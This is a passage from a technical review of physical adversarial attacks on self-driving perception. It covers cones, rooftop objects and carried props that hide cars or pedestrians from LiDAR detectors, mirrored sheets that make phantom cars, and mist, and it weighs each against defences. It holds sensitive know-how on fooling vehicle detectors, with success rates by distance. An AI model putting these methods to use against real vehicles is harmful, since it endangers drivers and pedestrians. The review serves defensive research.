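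### From the laboratory to a simulated drive

Cao, Wang and colleagues lost access to their test vehicle before they could try both sensors at full size, so they built a miniature road. They printed the cone at about one seventh of its size and recorded it with a phone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR. The Apollo 5.5 pair detected the normal cone at 19 of 20 positions and the adversarial one at 2. The older LiDAR network, for which they had not optimised the cone, detected the normal cone at 16 positions and missed the adversarial one at 14 of those.

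This confirms that the shape still works when it is printed and measured by both real sensors. However, the conditions favoured a clear result, because the team chose the area where the detectors found the normal cone most often. That area's distance from the sensors corresponds to only 3 to 3.5 m on a real road, too close for a car at 25 mph to stop in time. Whether the cone could cause a collision therefore depends on whether it stays hidden from much farther away.

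In a driving simulation, Apollo 5.0 drove a virtual car at 30 km/h along a single-lane road with a cone in the middle. The car stopped in all 100 runs with the normal cone and hit the cone in all 100 runs with the adversarial one. According to the logs, both networks missed the adversarial cone in every frame. This goes further than the single-sweep results because the simulation covered the whole approach to the cone, with Apollo's complete software controlling the car.

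The 100% collision rate is not an estimate for real roads. All the runs used the same road, cone and speed, and differed only through small random variations in the simulator. The simulated sensor data may also be less noisy than real data.

Simple defences reduced the attack's success rate. Smoothing the sensor data lowered the rate on the cone from 100% to 66%, and the networks still detected the normal cone. Retraining YOLO v3 on adversarial examples lowered the rate on the bench to 69%. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could probably optimise around it, but the experiments did not test this.

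### Learned fusion and current detectors

Cao, Wang and colleagues did not test learned fusion, a major type of system in which a neural network combines the camera and LiDAR data, often before any objects have been detected in either. Such a network could in principle learn to rely on whichever sensor is more trustworthy.

Later experiments give little reason to count on that. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked five learned camera-LiDAR models with patches that affect only the camera. The patches lowered mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. A version aimed at one object lowered that object's score from 0.727 to 0.151. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* reports that adding LiDAR points above a car hid it from a fusion model, although the camera images were unchanged. If corrupting one sensor can be enough, learned fusion might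 make the attacker's task easier than rule-based fusion does. This remains an inference, because neither attack used an object that hides itself through its shape.

Adding radar is another possible defence, which Cao, Wang and colleagues suggested might make the attack harder. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, have since defeated a combination of LiDAR, camera and radar on a real test vehicle. They used two small objects to hide a nearby vehicle rather than the objects themselves. The attack relied on the objects' colour and metal surfaces as well as their positions.

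Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved away from objects that hide themselves. Li and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors, but the people they hid were carrying props. In their simulations, combinations of objects influenced detection more than any attribute of a single object, which suggests that sculpting one shape may not be the most effective approach on newer detectors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few target fusion and that real-world testing is limited. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that digital camera disturbances severely degraded current camera-radar systems, but these involved no inserted object.

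None of these studies repeats the LiDAR-Adv test on a current detector, so the result is confirmed only for several Apollo releases. Part of the reason may be that many research detectors report only cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Such a detector ignores even a plain crate, so an attack that hides the crate achieves nothing. Apollo can report a crate as an unknown obstacle, so an attacker has a detection to suppress. A fair test on newer software would need a detector that reliably reports the plain object, such as one trained on nuScenes, a public driving dataset that labels traffic cones and barriers.

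## Hiding the vehicle that carries the object

Almost every driving detector reports cars, so researchers can test an attack that hides a car on far more detectors than one that hides a crate. In 2020, Tu and colleagues hid cars from detectors by placing an object on the roof. They chose the roof because gravity holds the object in place there, it doesn't obstruct other traffic, and nearby vehicles rarely block the sensor's view of it. Drivers also carry canoes, bicycles and furniture on their roofs, so a detector may have to handle an unusual load even when there is no attacker.

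### One mesh for thousands of cars

Tu and colleagues wanted to make a universal object that would hide any car in any scene. They used every car in KITTI with at least ten LiDAR points: 6,864 in the training set and 6,544 in the validation set.

Point clouds don't label a car's roof, and many cars in KITTI return too few points to show it clearly. The team therefore fitted a car model from an in-house library to each car's points and treated the top 20 cm of the model as the roof. The mesh sat at the centre of the roof and turned with the car. It started as a slightly flattened sphere and could grow to at most 1.4 m across and 1 m tall, the size of a large piece of cargo. All testing was done in simulation.

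### Lowering the score of every proposal

Tu and colleagues used the IoU-weighted loss introduced earlier, summed over every proposal (candidate box) whose confidence and IoU are both above 0.1. For each proposal $k$, the penalty $-\log(1-\sigma(s_k))$ is cross-entropy, a standard training loss, with "not a car" treated as the correct answer. The penalty is 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.1.

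The slope of the loss with respect to a proposal's raw score shows where the optimiser concentrates its effort:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \text{IoU}_k\,\sigma(s_k)$$

A proposal with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 has a slope of 0.72, twelve times the slope of 0.06 for a proposal with an IoU of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.3. Once a proposal's confidence falls to 0.1, it drops out of the sum and no longer affects the optimisation.

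The detector drops duplicate boxes only at its last step, so the attack fails if even one proposal survives. If a car has ten proposals, each with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8, and the attack lowers the confidence of nine of them to below 0.1, the loss falls by 90% but the detector still reports the car. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the car is hidden, and a detector that produces more proposals per car should be harder to fool.

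### Results on four detectors

The main target was PIXOR, which divides space into voxels, records only whether each one is occupied, and predicts boxes as seen from above. A second version of PIXOR records the density of points around each voxel. The other two targets were PointPillars and PointRCNN, which works on the raw points.

An object optimised against PIXOR hid 77.3% of the cars that PIXOR had found without it. The rate was 80.9% for the density version of PIXOR, 57.5% for PointPillars and 32.3% for PointRCNN. These figures include cars whose boxes moved enough for their bird's-eye-view IoU to fall below 0.7.

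Tu and colleagues suggest that PointRCNN resisted the attack because it proposes a box from every point. A nearby car returns many points and so gets many proposals. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack suppresses each proposal with 99% probability, independently of the others. It would then suppress all of 50 proposals 61% of the time, but all of 300 only 5% of the time. Real proposals are not independent, but the measured results fit this explanation. The success rate on PointRCNN was close to zero near the sensor and rose with distance, as the number of points fell.

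The attack on PointRCNN was weakest for nearby cars, which a following vehicle most urgently needs to detect. Nearby cars were also the hardest to hide from the standard PIXOR, but they were the easiest to hide from its density version, even though both versions use the same network. Tu and colleagues speculate that density values carry more detailed information near the sensor, where there are more points, and that the attack can exploit this detail.

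They also tested whether an object optimised against one detector would work on another:

| Object optimised against | Tested on PIXOR | PIXOR (density) | PointRCNN | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 66.0% | 20.1% | 8.2% |
| PointPillars | 54.9% | 38.4% | 28.4% | 57.5% |
| PointRCNN | 33.3% | 33.7% | 32.3% | 20.5% |

The attack transfers much better from PointPillars to PIXOR than in the other direction. The object made to attack PointPillars hid 54.9% of cars from PIXOR, while the one made to attack PIXOR hid only 8.2% from PointPillars. Both PointPillars and PointRCNN process individual points with a learned network before they merge information from different heights, and Tu and colleagues think this makes them more robust to rooftop objects. In support of this explanation, PIXOR became much harder to attack when they gave it the pillar features of PointPillars and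 left the rest of the network unchanged.

An object's success rate could change even between two copies of the same detector. The team trained PIXOR twice from different random starting points and optimised an object against each copy. The first object's success rate fell from 77.3% on its own copy to 53.9% on the other, while the second object did about equally well on both (72.1% and 73.5%). An attacker who knows a detector's architecture but not its parameters could therefore still expect to hide more than half of the cars.

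### Furniture on the roof, and a defence

To make the attack more realistic, Tu and colleagues replaced the sphere with models of household objects, such as a couch. The optimiser could move each vertex by at most 3 cm, so the altered objects still looked like the originals, and a separate shape classifier recognised them more than 92% of the time.

They also tried two defences that retrain the detector. The first, data augmentation, places a random closed mesh, unrelated to any attack, on one car in every training scene. The second is a low-compute form of adversarial training that updates a mesh on the car's roof by one step towards hiding the car for each training step of the network. The mesh restarts from a new random shape every 30 steps. After each defence, they optimised a new object against the retrained detector, which is a fairer test than reusing the old one.

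The table gives the share of cars hidden from PIXOR.

| Object | Unaltered | Optimised | Optimised, after random-mesh training | Optimised, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form mesh | – | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
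| Bicycle | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |

An ordinary couch made the detector miss almost a quarter of the cars it had found before. Optimising the couch roughly tripled that rate, while optimising the chair added only nine percentage points. The optimiser could also rotate each object freely and move it by up to 10 cm, so some of the gain may come from a better position rather than the altered shape.

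An unaltered household object hides 14% to 27% of cars from PIXOR, so a transfer rate of 8% or 20% on another detector may be due more to the presence of a load than to its shape.

Retraining barely changed PIXOR's ordinary accuracy. Its average precision on the standard KITTI validation set was 74.37 before retraining, 74.92 after training with random meshes and 73.97 after adversarial training. After random-mesh training, every optimised household object hid fewer cars than its unaltered version had hidden before. For instance, the optimised couch hid 12.4%, while the plain couch had hidden 23.3% from the original detector. Much of the original weakness therefore seems to come from the rarity of rooftop loads in KITTI.

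There is less agreement on how well such training would protect a car on the road. In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the training depends on knowing the type of attack in advance and generalises poorly to objects of other sizes, shapes and positions. Tu and colleagues used random meshes with a wide range of shapes but placed all of them on roofs, so their results don't show whether the retrained detector would detect a car carrying an object on the back.

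### Why a printed shape may stop working

Tu and colleagues wrote that an attacker could 3D-print their mesh, but they did not print it. AE-Morpher, which Zhu and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2024, starts from the finding that such shapes often fail under more realistic conditions. Zhu and colleagues made an object with much the same method as Tu and colleagues, and it failed a commercial printability check because its surface wasn't closed and many of its faces intersected.

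They trace the loss of effect to the gaps between beams. The optimiser adjusts an object's vertices, but a real beam is more likely to land on one of the faces between them. This matters a great deal on a jagged surface, because where the surface slopes away from the sensor at 45°, a beam that lands 5 cm higher than expected measures a point 5 cm nearer or farther away. To check this, Zhu and colleagues moved a LiDAR back and forth in front of a figurine and then a box. The figurine's point cloud changed a lot, while the box's hardly changed.

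AE-Morpher keeps the vertices that contribute most to the attack and replaces the area around them with flat, upright surfaces that face the sensor. A beam that lands a few centimetres off target on such a surface still returns a point at nearly the same depth. The sensor therefore records the result of the original optimisation more reliably, and the optimisation itself is unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues made 200 objects for each of two detectors. Every object hid a car at 15 m in the digital calculation. The researchers then put the objects on the back of a car in a driving simulator and counted how many still hid it.

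| Detector and object | 10 m | 14 m | 15 m | 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, original | 46.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% | 34.5% |
| PointPillars, rebuilt | 51.5% | 65.0% | 84.0% | 41.0% |
| PointRCNN, original | 38.5% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 44.5% |
| PointRCNN, rebuilt | 41.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 50.5% |

Even in a simulator, around half of the original objects failed at the distance they were optimised for. Flat surfaces helped a lot at 14 m and 15 m but much less at 10 m and 16 m. On PointPillars, moving the car from 15 m to 16 m cut the rebuilt objects' success rate from 84% to 41%, so they also depend on where the LiDAR beams land.

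The next test used Apollo 7.0, which includes PointPillars, and a simulated vehicle that drove towards the car from behind. Here the success rate is the share of frames in which Apollo failed to detect the car. Averaged over five objects, rebuilding raised the success rate from 59% to 98% when the vehicle approached from 10 m away, and from 71% to 86% when it approached from 20 m. When the vehicle approached in the next lane, and so scanned the car at an angle, the rebuilt objects averaged 83% to 85%.

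For one of the rebuilt objects, Apollo missed the car in every frame within 10 m but in only 82% of frames within 20 m, so it presumably detected the car several times between 10 and 20 m before losing it. A self-driving car that stored those detections might still slow down, and a count of missed frames doesn't measure that.

Seen from behind, the original objects averaged 2.8 square metres, about the area of the whole rear of a car 2 m wide and 1.5 m high. In the earlier experiments on pedestrians, plain cubes alone produced high success rates, which suggests that an object of this size could hide a good deal by occlusion alone. Occlusion can't explain why the rebuilt objects did better, though, since they averaged only 0.9 square metres. One rebuilt object covered just 17% of the car's rear and still hid it in 80.7% of frames from 20 m. The simulated tests included no plain object of the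 same size, so they don't show how much of either result comes from occlusion.

Zhu and colleagues included a plain object for comparison in a real test. At night, they put a rebuilt object on the roof of a car and slowly moved a 16-beam LiDAR towards the car from about 12 m away. PointPillars missed the car in 71.4% of the recorded frames, but detected it every time with plain cardboard on the roof instead. In a daytime test with a different car and the object on the boot lid, the attack's success rate was 80.8% between 12 m and 3 m.

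This is the best physical evidence that an object can hide the vehicle carrying it, and the cardboard result suggests that not every load would work. The evidence comes from two cars, one sensor and one detector, at distances shorter than the 15 m that Zhu and colleagues give as the braking distance at 50 km/h. The simulated sensor had 64 beams, so sparser data from the physical sensor may partly explain why the success rates were lower than in simulation.

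### Filters and extra sensors

The rebuilt objects leave irregular lines in the LiDAR scan that normal vehicles don't, so Zhu and colleagues tried smoothing the data to remove those lines. This cut their attack's success rate on PointPillars from 84% to 22.5%. Unlike retraining PIXOR, smoothing made the detector noticeably worse at ordinary detection. Average precision fell from 86.6 to 80.8 for cars, from 51.5 to 42.5 for pedestrians and from 81.9 to 62.9 for cyclists. Zhang and colleagues add that smoothing fails when the attacker uses common objects, which have no unusual surface to smooth away.

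Adding a second LiDAR with its own detector lowered the attack's success rate by at most about 10%, even though Zhu and colleagues counted the attack as a failure if either detector found the car. Both detectors were PointPillars models. A different type of detector might have helped more, because adversarial objects transferred poorly from PIXOR to PointPillars.

Another approach is to look for the empty region that a car leaves behind it in the point cloud, since the car blocks laser beams whether or not a detector reports it. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) treats such regions as evidence of an obstacle. According to Zhang and colleagues, a shadow-based method of this kind takes tens of seconds per scene, far too long for a moving car. They instead propose a generative model that removes suspicious points before the detector runs,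 and they report high detection rates with little delay, in simulation and on real data.

A rooftop object can also carry a pattern that misleads an image network, so adding cameras does not solve the problem by itself. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) found that a single universal object could hide different host vehicles from detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data. Adversarial training and a step that removes noise from the network's internal features together made the detectors significantly more robust.

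*Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of combining the sensors. Cascaded models use each sensor's data separately, while fusion models learn from both at once. A single object with an optimised shape and texture hid the car carrying it from each type of model more than half of the time, and the camera contributed more to the attack's success than the LiDAR did. A high success rate against a combined system may therefore reflect weaknesses in its camera network more than in its handling of LiDAR data. *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models* (2021), by the same four researchers, reports that attacking both sensors together cut a cascaded model's detection accuracy by nearly 73%.

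### How much a plain sphere achieves

If a plain couch can hide a quarter of cars, the success rate of an optimised object overstates the effect of the optimisation. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues measured how much optimisation adds by placing the unoptimised starting sphere on the cars in KITTI. They compared it with the method of Tu and colleagues and with two newer losses of their own. Besides PointPillars and PointRCNN, they tested Voxel R-CNN and SECOND, which use voxels, and PV-RCNN, which combines voxels with raw points.

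The table shows the relative fall in average precision for the sphere and for the better of the two newer attacks.

| Detector | Sphere, from above | Optimised, from above | Sphere, 3D | Optimised, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.1% | 23.6% | 26.3% | 44.3% |
| PointRCNN | 10.2% | 26.7% | 15.3% | 37.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% | 14.0% | 21.5% | 32.0% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% | 15.0% | 11.2% | 29.8% |
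| SECOND | 1.3% | 7.8% | 9.6% | 17.5% |

On PointPillars, the sphere alone caused about 60% of the drop in 3D precision that the best optimised shape caused. Across the five detectors, this proportion ranged from 37% to 67%.

When boxes were compared only from above, the sphere had far less effect, and its share on PointPillars was 30%. The difference probably comes from boxes that the detector stretches upwards to include the sphere, which count as errors only in 3D. Optimisation therefore contributes more to errors in locating or detecting the car than one would infer from the 3D figures. This also reconciles the results with those of Tu and colleagues, who compared boxes only from above and found that their starting sphere had little effect.

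The older method did less well in this comparison. It cut PointPillars' bird's-eye-view average precision by 12.2%, although Tu and colleagues had reported hiding 57.5% of cars from the same type of detector. Some of the gap must come from the measures, because a car counts as hidden once its confidence falls below a fixed cut-off, but its low-scoring box can still contribute to average precision. The two teams also used different trained networks and optimisers, so it isn't possible to say how much each factor matters. On PV-RCNN, the older method cut 3D average precision by 7.0%, while the sphere it started from cut it by 21.5%.

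Optimised shapes often lost their advantage over the sphere when they were used against a different detector. Shapes that Cheng and colleagues optimised against Voxel R-CNN cut PointPillars' 3D precision by about 24% to 25%, slightly less than the sphere's 26.3%. One exception was a shape optimised against PointRCNN, which cut it by 57.3%. That was more than the shapes optimised against PointPillars itself achieved, so those can't have been the most damaging shapes possible. Size helped transfer more consistently than any other feature. Objects that covered a larger area when seen from above caused a larger loss of bird's-eye-view precision on detectors they weren't designed for.

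The sphere's results were closest to those of the optimised shapes when the test data changed. Cheng and colleagues optimised objects on KITTI and tested them on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. On PV-RCNN, the sphere reduced 3D precision by 41.2% and the best optimised shape by 40.5%. On SECOND, the figures were 47.0% and 46.1%, and on Voxel R-CNN both were 32.0%. Optimisation still made a clear difference on PointRCNN, where it increased the reduction from 48.3% to 61.9%.

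Height can't explain the sphere's effect here, because the losses measured from above were nearly as large on three of these four detectors. But the scoring method may have made any load look more harmful. The CARLA dataset had no car boxes, so Cheng and colleagues used each detector's own output on the unaltered scenes as the truth. The test therefore measures how much the output changes when something appears on the roof, so a box that moved closer to the car's real position could count as an error.

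The last comparison used four driving scenarios in CARLA, with PointPillars as the detector. In the first, a car cuts into the lane ahead. In the second, the vehicle with the LiDAR follows another car, and in the third it also has to avoid an obstacle. In the fourth, it overtakes a car in the way and continues to follow one farther ahead. Each cell gives the average precision on clean data, then with random noise added to the sensor data.

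| Scenario | No load | Plain sphere | Method of Tu and colleagues | Best newer shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.17 |
| Following | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.37 | 0.51 / 0.30 | 0.36 / 0.20 |
| Following with an obstacle | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.26 |
| Overtaking, then following | 0.35 / 0.51 | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.21 |

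On clean data, the sphere had almost no effect in the cut-in and overtaking scenarios, so optimisation accounted for nearly all of the loss there. With noise, the sphere accounted for between 57% and 82% of the loss in every scenario. Its share may have risen so much because noise blurs an object's fine shape but doesn't hide that something large is on the roof.

Oddly, noise made the detector considerably better at finding cars without a load in two of the scenarios, perhaps because the clean simulated data was too regular for a network trained on real scans. The scenarios measure only detection, not whether a car would have braked late or crashed. Cheng and colleagues also printed one of their objects and tested it on a small car as a demonstration, but they didn't measure how often the attack works.

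The experiments suggest that unfamiliar loads create much of the weakness and that optimisation makes it worse by an amount that depends on the detector and the data. Training PIXOR on random shapes cut the attack's success from 77.3% to 14.4%, which would be unlikely if the danger lay only in one carefully chosen surface. But the plain cardboard in the road test of Zhu and colleagues had no effect, so an unfamiliar load isn't always enough. None of these teams reports comparing the sphere with an optimised object on a detector trained with rooftop loads, a test that would separate the two effects much better.

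## Hiding people and vehicles with props, shadows and mist

An attacker may not need an optimised shape, because a plain sphere on a car's roof can have much of the same effect. Researchers have also tested everyday props, mirrored sheets, and clouds of water mist or smoke. Some of these attacks succeed as often as the best optimised shapes, though a prop or cloud can also hide its target simply by blocking the LiDAR's view of it.

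### What makes a pedestrian hard to detect

Before designing an attack, Li and colleagues measured which changes to a simulated pedestrian affect detection most. In CARLA, they masked out parts of the body model to change its topology (overall form) or connectivity (how its parts join). They also altered the intensity of its reflections and, in a further test, gave the pedestrian objects to carry. The table shows the share of pedestrians that each detector found, averaged over three simulated scenes.

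| Detector | Unaltered | Topology | Connectivity | Intensity | Carried objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 90.7% | 50.4% | 81.0% | 73.0% | 34.9% |
| IA-SSD | 83.8% | 21.8% | 68.8% | 66.2% | 31.0% |
| SAFDNet | 94.2% | 87.5% | 85.2% | 86.9% | 30.0% |
| VoxelNeXt | 84.6% | 84.5% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 21.5% |
| HEDNet | 86.9% | 84.1% | 75.5% | 72.5% | 22.2% |
| PDV | 80.4% | 80.1% | 64.8% | 64.2% | 14.1% |

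Changing the topology had a large effect only on PointRCNN and IA-SSD, the two detectors that work on raw points. Li and colleagues conclude that changes to a single body do not generalise across detectors. Their data support this for topology, but changes to connectivity and intensity lowered every detector's rate, by about 6 to 22 percentage points depending on the scene.

Carried objects had by far the largest effect on five of the six detectors. In individual scenes, they cut detection from 76.4–96.3% to 9.9–37.6%. The effect varied considerably with distance but little with viewing angle or the vehicle's speed.

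### A search over descriptions

Li and colleagues built an attack called OBJVanish on this finding. It searches over written descriptions of a person carrying something, such as "holding an umbrella on the head". Each description combines one of 7 verbs, one of 13 objects and one of 8 positions, which gives 728 combinations.

Words are separate choices with no gradient between them, so the search works on blends of descriptions. A text encoder turns each description $i$ into an array of numbers $E_i$, and the search combines the arrays with adjustable weights:

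$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{728} w_i E_i$$

Each weight $w_i$ is the product of separate weights for the description's verb, object and position. A text-to-3D model turns the blend $E$ into a figure, a renderer inserts the figure into a point cloud, and the detector scores it. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the score, and the process repeats for 300 steps.

The score is the highest confidence among the boxes that overlap the person well enough. It stays high until the attack has suppressed every such box, whereas the summed loss for rooftop meshes can fall a long way even though one box remains. However, the score's gradient comes from only one box at a time.

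A generated figure is digital, so nobody can carry it, and printing one at human size would be expensive. A second optimisation therefore approximates the figure with 3D models of real props, adjusting their positions, rotations and sizes.

In simulation, OBJVanish had a 94.6% success rate on PointRCNN. The team's own version of Tu and colleagues' method reached 79.3%, and two attacks that edit points digitally reached 62.9% and 64.2%. The attacks can change the scene in different ways, and only OBJVanish can put a large everyday item in front of the person.

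A comparison with random descriptions better shows what the search adds. Li and colleagues optimised the descriptions against PointRCNN and averaged the success rate over all six detectors.

| Parts of the description the search chose | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (random description) | 71.0% |
| Verb | 62.8% |
| Verb and object | 77.3% |
| Verb, object and position | 87.7% |

A randomly chosen description succeeded 71.0% of the time, and the full search added about 17 percentage points. Choosing only the verb did worse than choosing at random. There were only 728 basic descriptions, so the team could have tested each one to see how close the search came to the best. They don't report such a test. It would have needed repeated runs, because the text-to-3D model can generate different figures from the same words.

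### Occlusion or deception

The high rate for random descriptions again raises the question of whether the props mislead the network or simply block the sensor's view of the person.

Several results suggest that covering the body matters a lot. Plain cubes over the torso had a success rate of 80.4%, compared with an average of 87.7% for the optimised descriptions, and this gap is smaller than the standard deviation of 7.9 points reported with that average. The search also improved when it could choose the object and its position, which determine how much of the body is covered, but not when it could choose only the verb. Li and colleagues write that the cube experiment motivated them to favour props that cover the lower body.

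Yet a lack of data cannot explain every failure, because the detectors sometimes failed even when they had data on part of the person. A cube over the head leaves the torso and legs exposed to the sensor, and that attack still succeeded about half the time. A cube over the torso leaves the head and feet exposed. The cube also returns points of its own, so the sensor still measures an upright obstacle about as tall as a person.

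The most likely explanation is that these detectors perform poorly on partly covered people, and that the search finds props that cover the important parts. This is a real weakness, but exploiting it doesn't require a finely tuned adversarial shape. Li and colleagues don't report how many points still land on the person, or how well plain props of the same size and position perform, so it is hard to separate the effect of covering the person from the effect of the prop's shape. They also don't report whether training on people with props would help, as training on random rooftop meshes did for cars.

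### The field test

Li and colleagues also tested the props on a closed test field, using a stationary vehicle with a 128-beam LiDAR. Five people took part, and one of them carried the props. The test covered ten poses as that person walked towards the vehicle. The team had fine-tuned the detectors on about 5,000 labelled frames of real data.

The results table has nine columns for physical settings, but four of them (128 beams, walking towards the vehicle, sunny weather and slow speed) contain identical numbers for all six detectors, so they are a single baseline. In this baseline, the success rate ranged from 81.6% to 90.6% and averaged 86.5%. The average was almost the same in cloudy weather and at the faster speed, but fell to 78.8% for sideways movement.

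The columns for 32 and 64 beams average about 94% and 89%, which would fit with sparser data making a person easier to hide. But the description of the field test mentions only the 128-beam sensor, so the other two columns could come from thinned-out recordings or simulation and shouldn't count as field results without further evidence. The speed columns are also ambiguous, because Li and colleagues write about vehicle speed but their vehicle stood still. The figures may refer to the walking person's speed.

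The table gives no success rate for the same people without props or with randomly chosen props, so the test shows that the attack works with real people and a real sensor, but not how much the optimisation contributes there. Li and colleagues called the generated objects "truly invisible" in their 2025 preprint, but more cautiously called them "effectively invisible" in the version accepted at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

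### Gaps that look like shadows

An object's LiDAR shadow is the empty region behind it in the point cloud. A surface that returns few points leaves a similar gap even when no object blocks the laser pulses. A mirrored sheet lying on the road, for example, reflects the pulses away from the sensor.

In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) used such gaps to make detectors report a car on an empty road, an attack they call Shadow Hack. It aims to create a false object and hides only the sheet. But like props and mist, it removes points from the sensor's data and needs no sculpted surface.

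A detector can learn to detect a car in a gap because of how its training data was labelled. The KITTI annotators also used camera images to find and label cars that other objects hid from the LiDAR. Kobayashi and colleagues counted 28,242 labelled cars, of which 332 had no points inside their boxes and 2,820 (about 10%) had ten or fewer. A network trained on these labels is rewarded for reporting cars where it has almost no measurements.

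The effect also depends on the type of detector. PointPillars uses an overhead image, in which a gap appears as a blank patch surrounded by road. PointRCNN needs points to propose a box, and a gap contains none. In simulation, Shadow Hack never succeeded against PointRCNN.

The search for a suitable gap is much simpler than mesh optimisation. Kobayashi and colleagues described the gap as a trapezoid with end widths $a$ and $b$ and length $l$. For each shape, they counted how often the detector reported a car with a confidence above a threshold $\tau$:

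$$S(a,b,l) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[C(d_i,a,b,l) > \tau\big]$$

$C$ is the confidence when the sensor is at distance $d_i$, and the distances ranged from 7 to 17 m. The bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The search is a black-box method because it needs only the detector's output. Nearly rectangular gaps scored best, which fits the box-like shadows of the cars in KITTI.

### From simulation to the road

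The success rate of an earlier version of the attack varied greatly with the surroundings. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2024), in *WIP*, reported an average of 58% against PointPillars in ten simulated city scenes, but the rate in individual scenes ranged from 4% to 100%. The vehicle was stationary, and they optimised the gap's position and angle separately for each scene.

The 2025 version uses a single shape for all scenes. In a driving simulator, it succeeded against PointPillars more than 90% of the time at 12 to 19 m in all five scenes tested. Against SECOND-IoU, a voxel detector, its success rate was close to 100% from 8 to 23 m. The simulated sheet was ideal and returned no points.

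The useful range depends on the spacing of the beams on the road. For a sensor at height $h$ with an angle $\Delta\alpha$ (in radians) between rows, the gap between neighbouring rows at distance $d$ is roughly

$$\Delta d \approx \frac{d^2 + h^2}{h}\,\Delta\alpha$$

The simulated sensor had 64 rows spread over 45° and stood 1.73 m above the ground, so its rows of points on the ground were about 0.75 m apart at 10 m and about 3 m apart at 20 m. At 20 m, a gap the length of a car removes only one or two rows. When Kobayashi and colleagues tried sensors with 40 and 128 beams, the attack still worked but at different distances.

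In the physical test, a stationary sensor recorded 50 frames at each of five distances from a mirrored sheet. In separate measurements with five sensors, such sheets had removed 96.5% to 99.8% of the points on average. The table shows how often each detector reported a car that wasn't there.

| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
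| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The attack worked with a real sensor, but over a much shorter range than in simulation. At 20 m, the simulated attack succeeded almost every time against both detectors, but on the road it failed completely against PointPillars and mostly failed against SECOND-IoU. The 50 frames at each distance show nearly the same view, so the table is closer to ten separate trials than to 500. The simulated tests used the detectors' default confidence threshold of only 0.1, and a stricter threshold might remove some of the false cars. The sheets also stopped working well when covered in water droplets, because the wet surface returned more points.

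### Dependence on labels, and a check on empty boxes

Kobayashi and colleagues found that Shadow Hack failed against versions of PointPillars trained on the nuScenes and Lyft datasets, which label only objects with LiDAR points on them. To test their explanation, they relabelled KITTI by a similar rule and retrained the detector, and the attack became much less effective. This is strong evidence that the labels for hidden cars cause most of the weakness, because the relabelling left the recordings and the network design unchanged.

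However, Kobayashi and colleagues argue that developers need these labels to teach a system to keep track of a car that briefly disappears behind another vehicle.

They therefore propose BBValidator, a check that runs after the detector. It counts the points inside each reported box and discards the box if there are too few. It can first raise the bottom of the box slightly, so that points on the road surface don't count as part of a car.

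With suitable settings, BBValidator removed the false car from all 111 successful attack frames. It changed PointPillars' average precision on KITTI by no more than 0.013 percentage points. One of the effective settings requires at least 19 points per box. At the beam spacing used in the earlier cube calculation, the rear of a car 2 m wide and 1.5 m high returns that many points up to about 85 m away, so the rule should rarely reject a car in plain view. It is more likely to reject a nearby car mostly hidden behind something. The experiments did not test an attacker who knew about the check.

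Combining LiDAR with a camera did not prevent false detections in the system Kobayashi and colleagues tested, because the system accepted a car if either sensor detected one. During one simulated approach, the camera network detected no car in any of 80 frames, but the LiDAR network, and therefore the combined system, detected one in 33 of them. Requiring both sensors to agree would have rejected all 33 false detections, but it would also have let an attacker hide a real car by defeating just one sensor.

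Counting points is also unlikely to catch false objects that contain real measurements. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) studies flat roadside mirrors that redirect the beams onto a real object. The sensor then records real points from that object in the wrong place, so a box around them is not empty.

### Mist and smoke

Water mist and smoke block LiDAR beams and return points of their own. In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* (AAAI 2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues studied whether such clouds can hide vehicles. They recorded a dataset with a 32-beam LiDAR in an open factory building, spraying mist or releasing smoke at the front, rear and sides of a car. For the mist recordings, they placed the sensor 10 m from the car and varied the water pressure and the mist's distance from the car.

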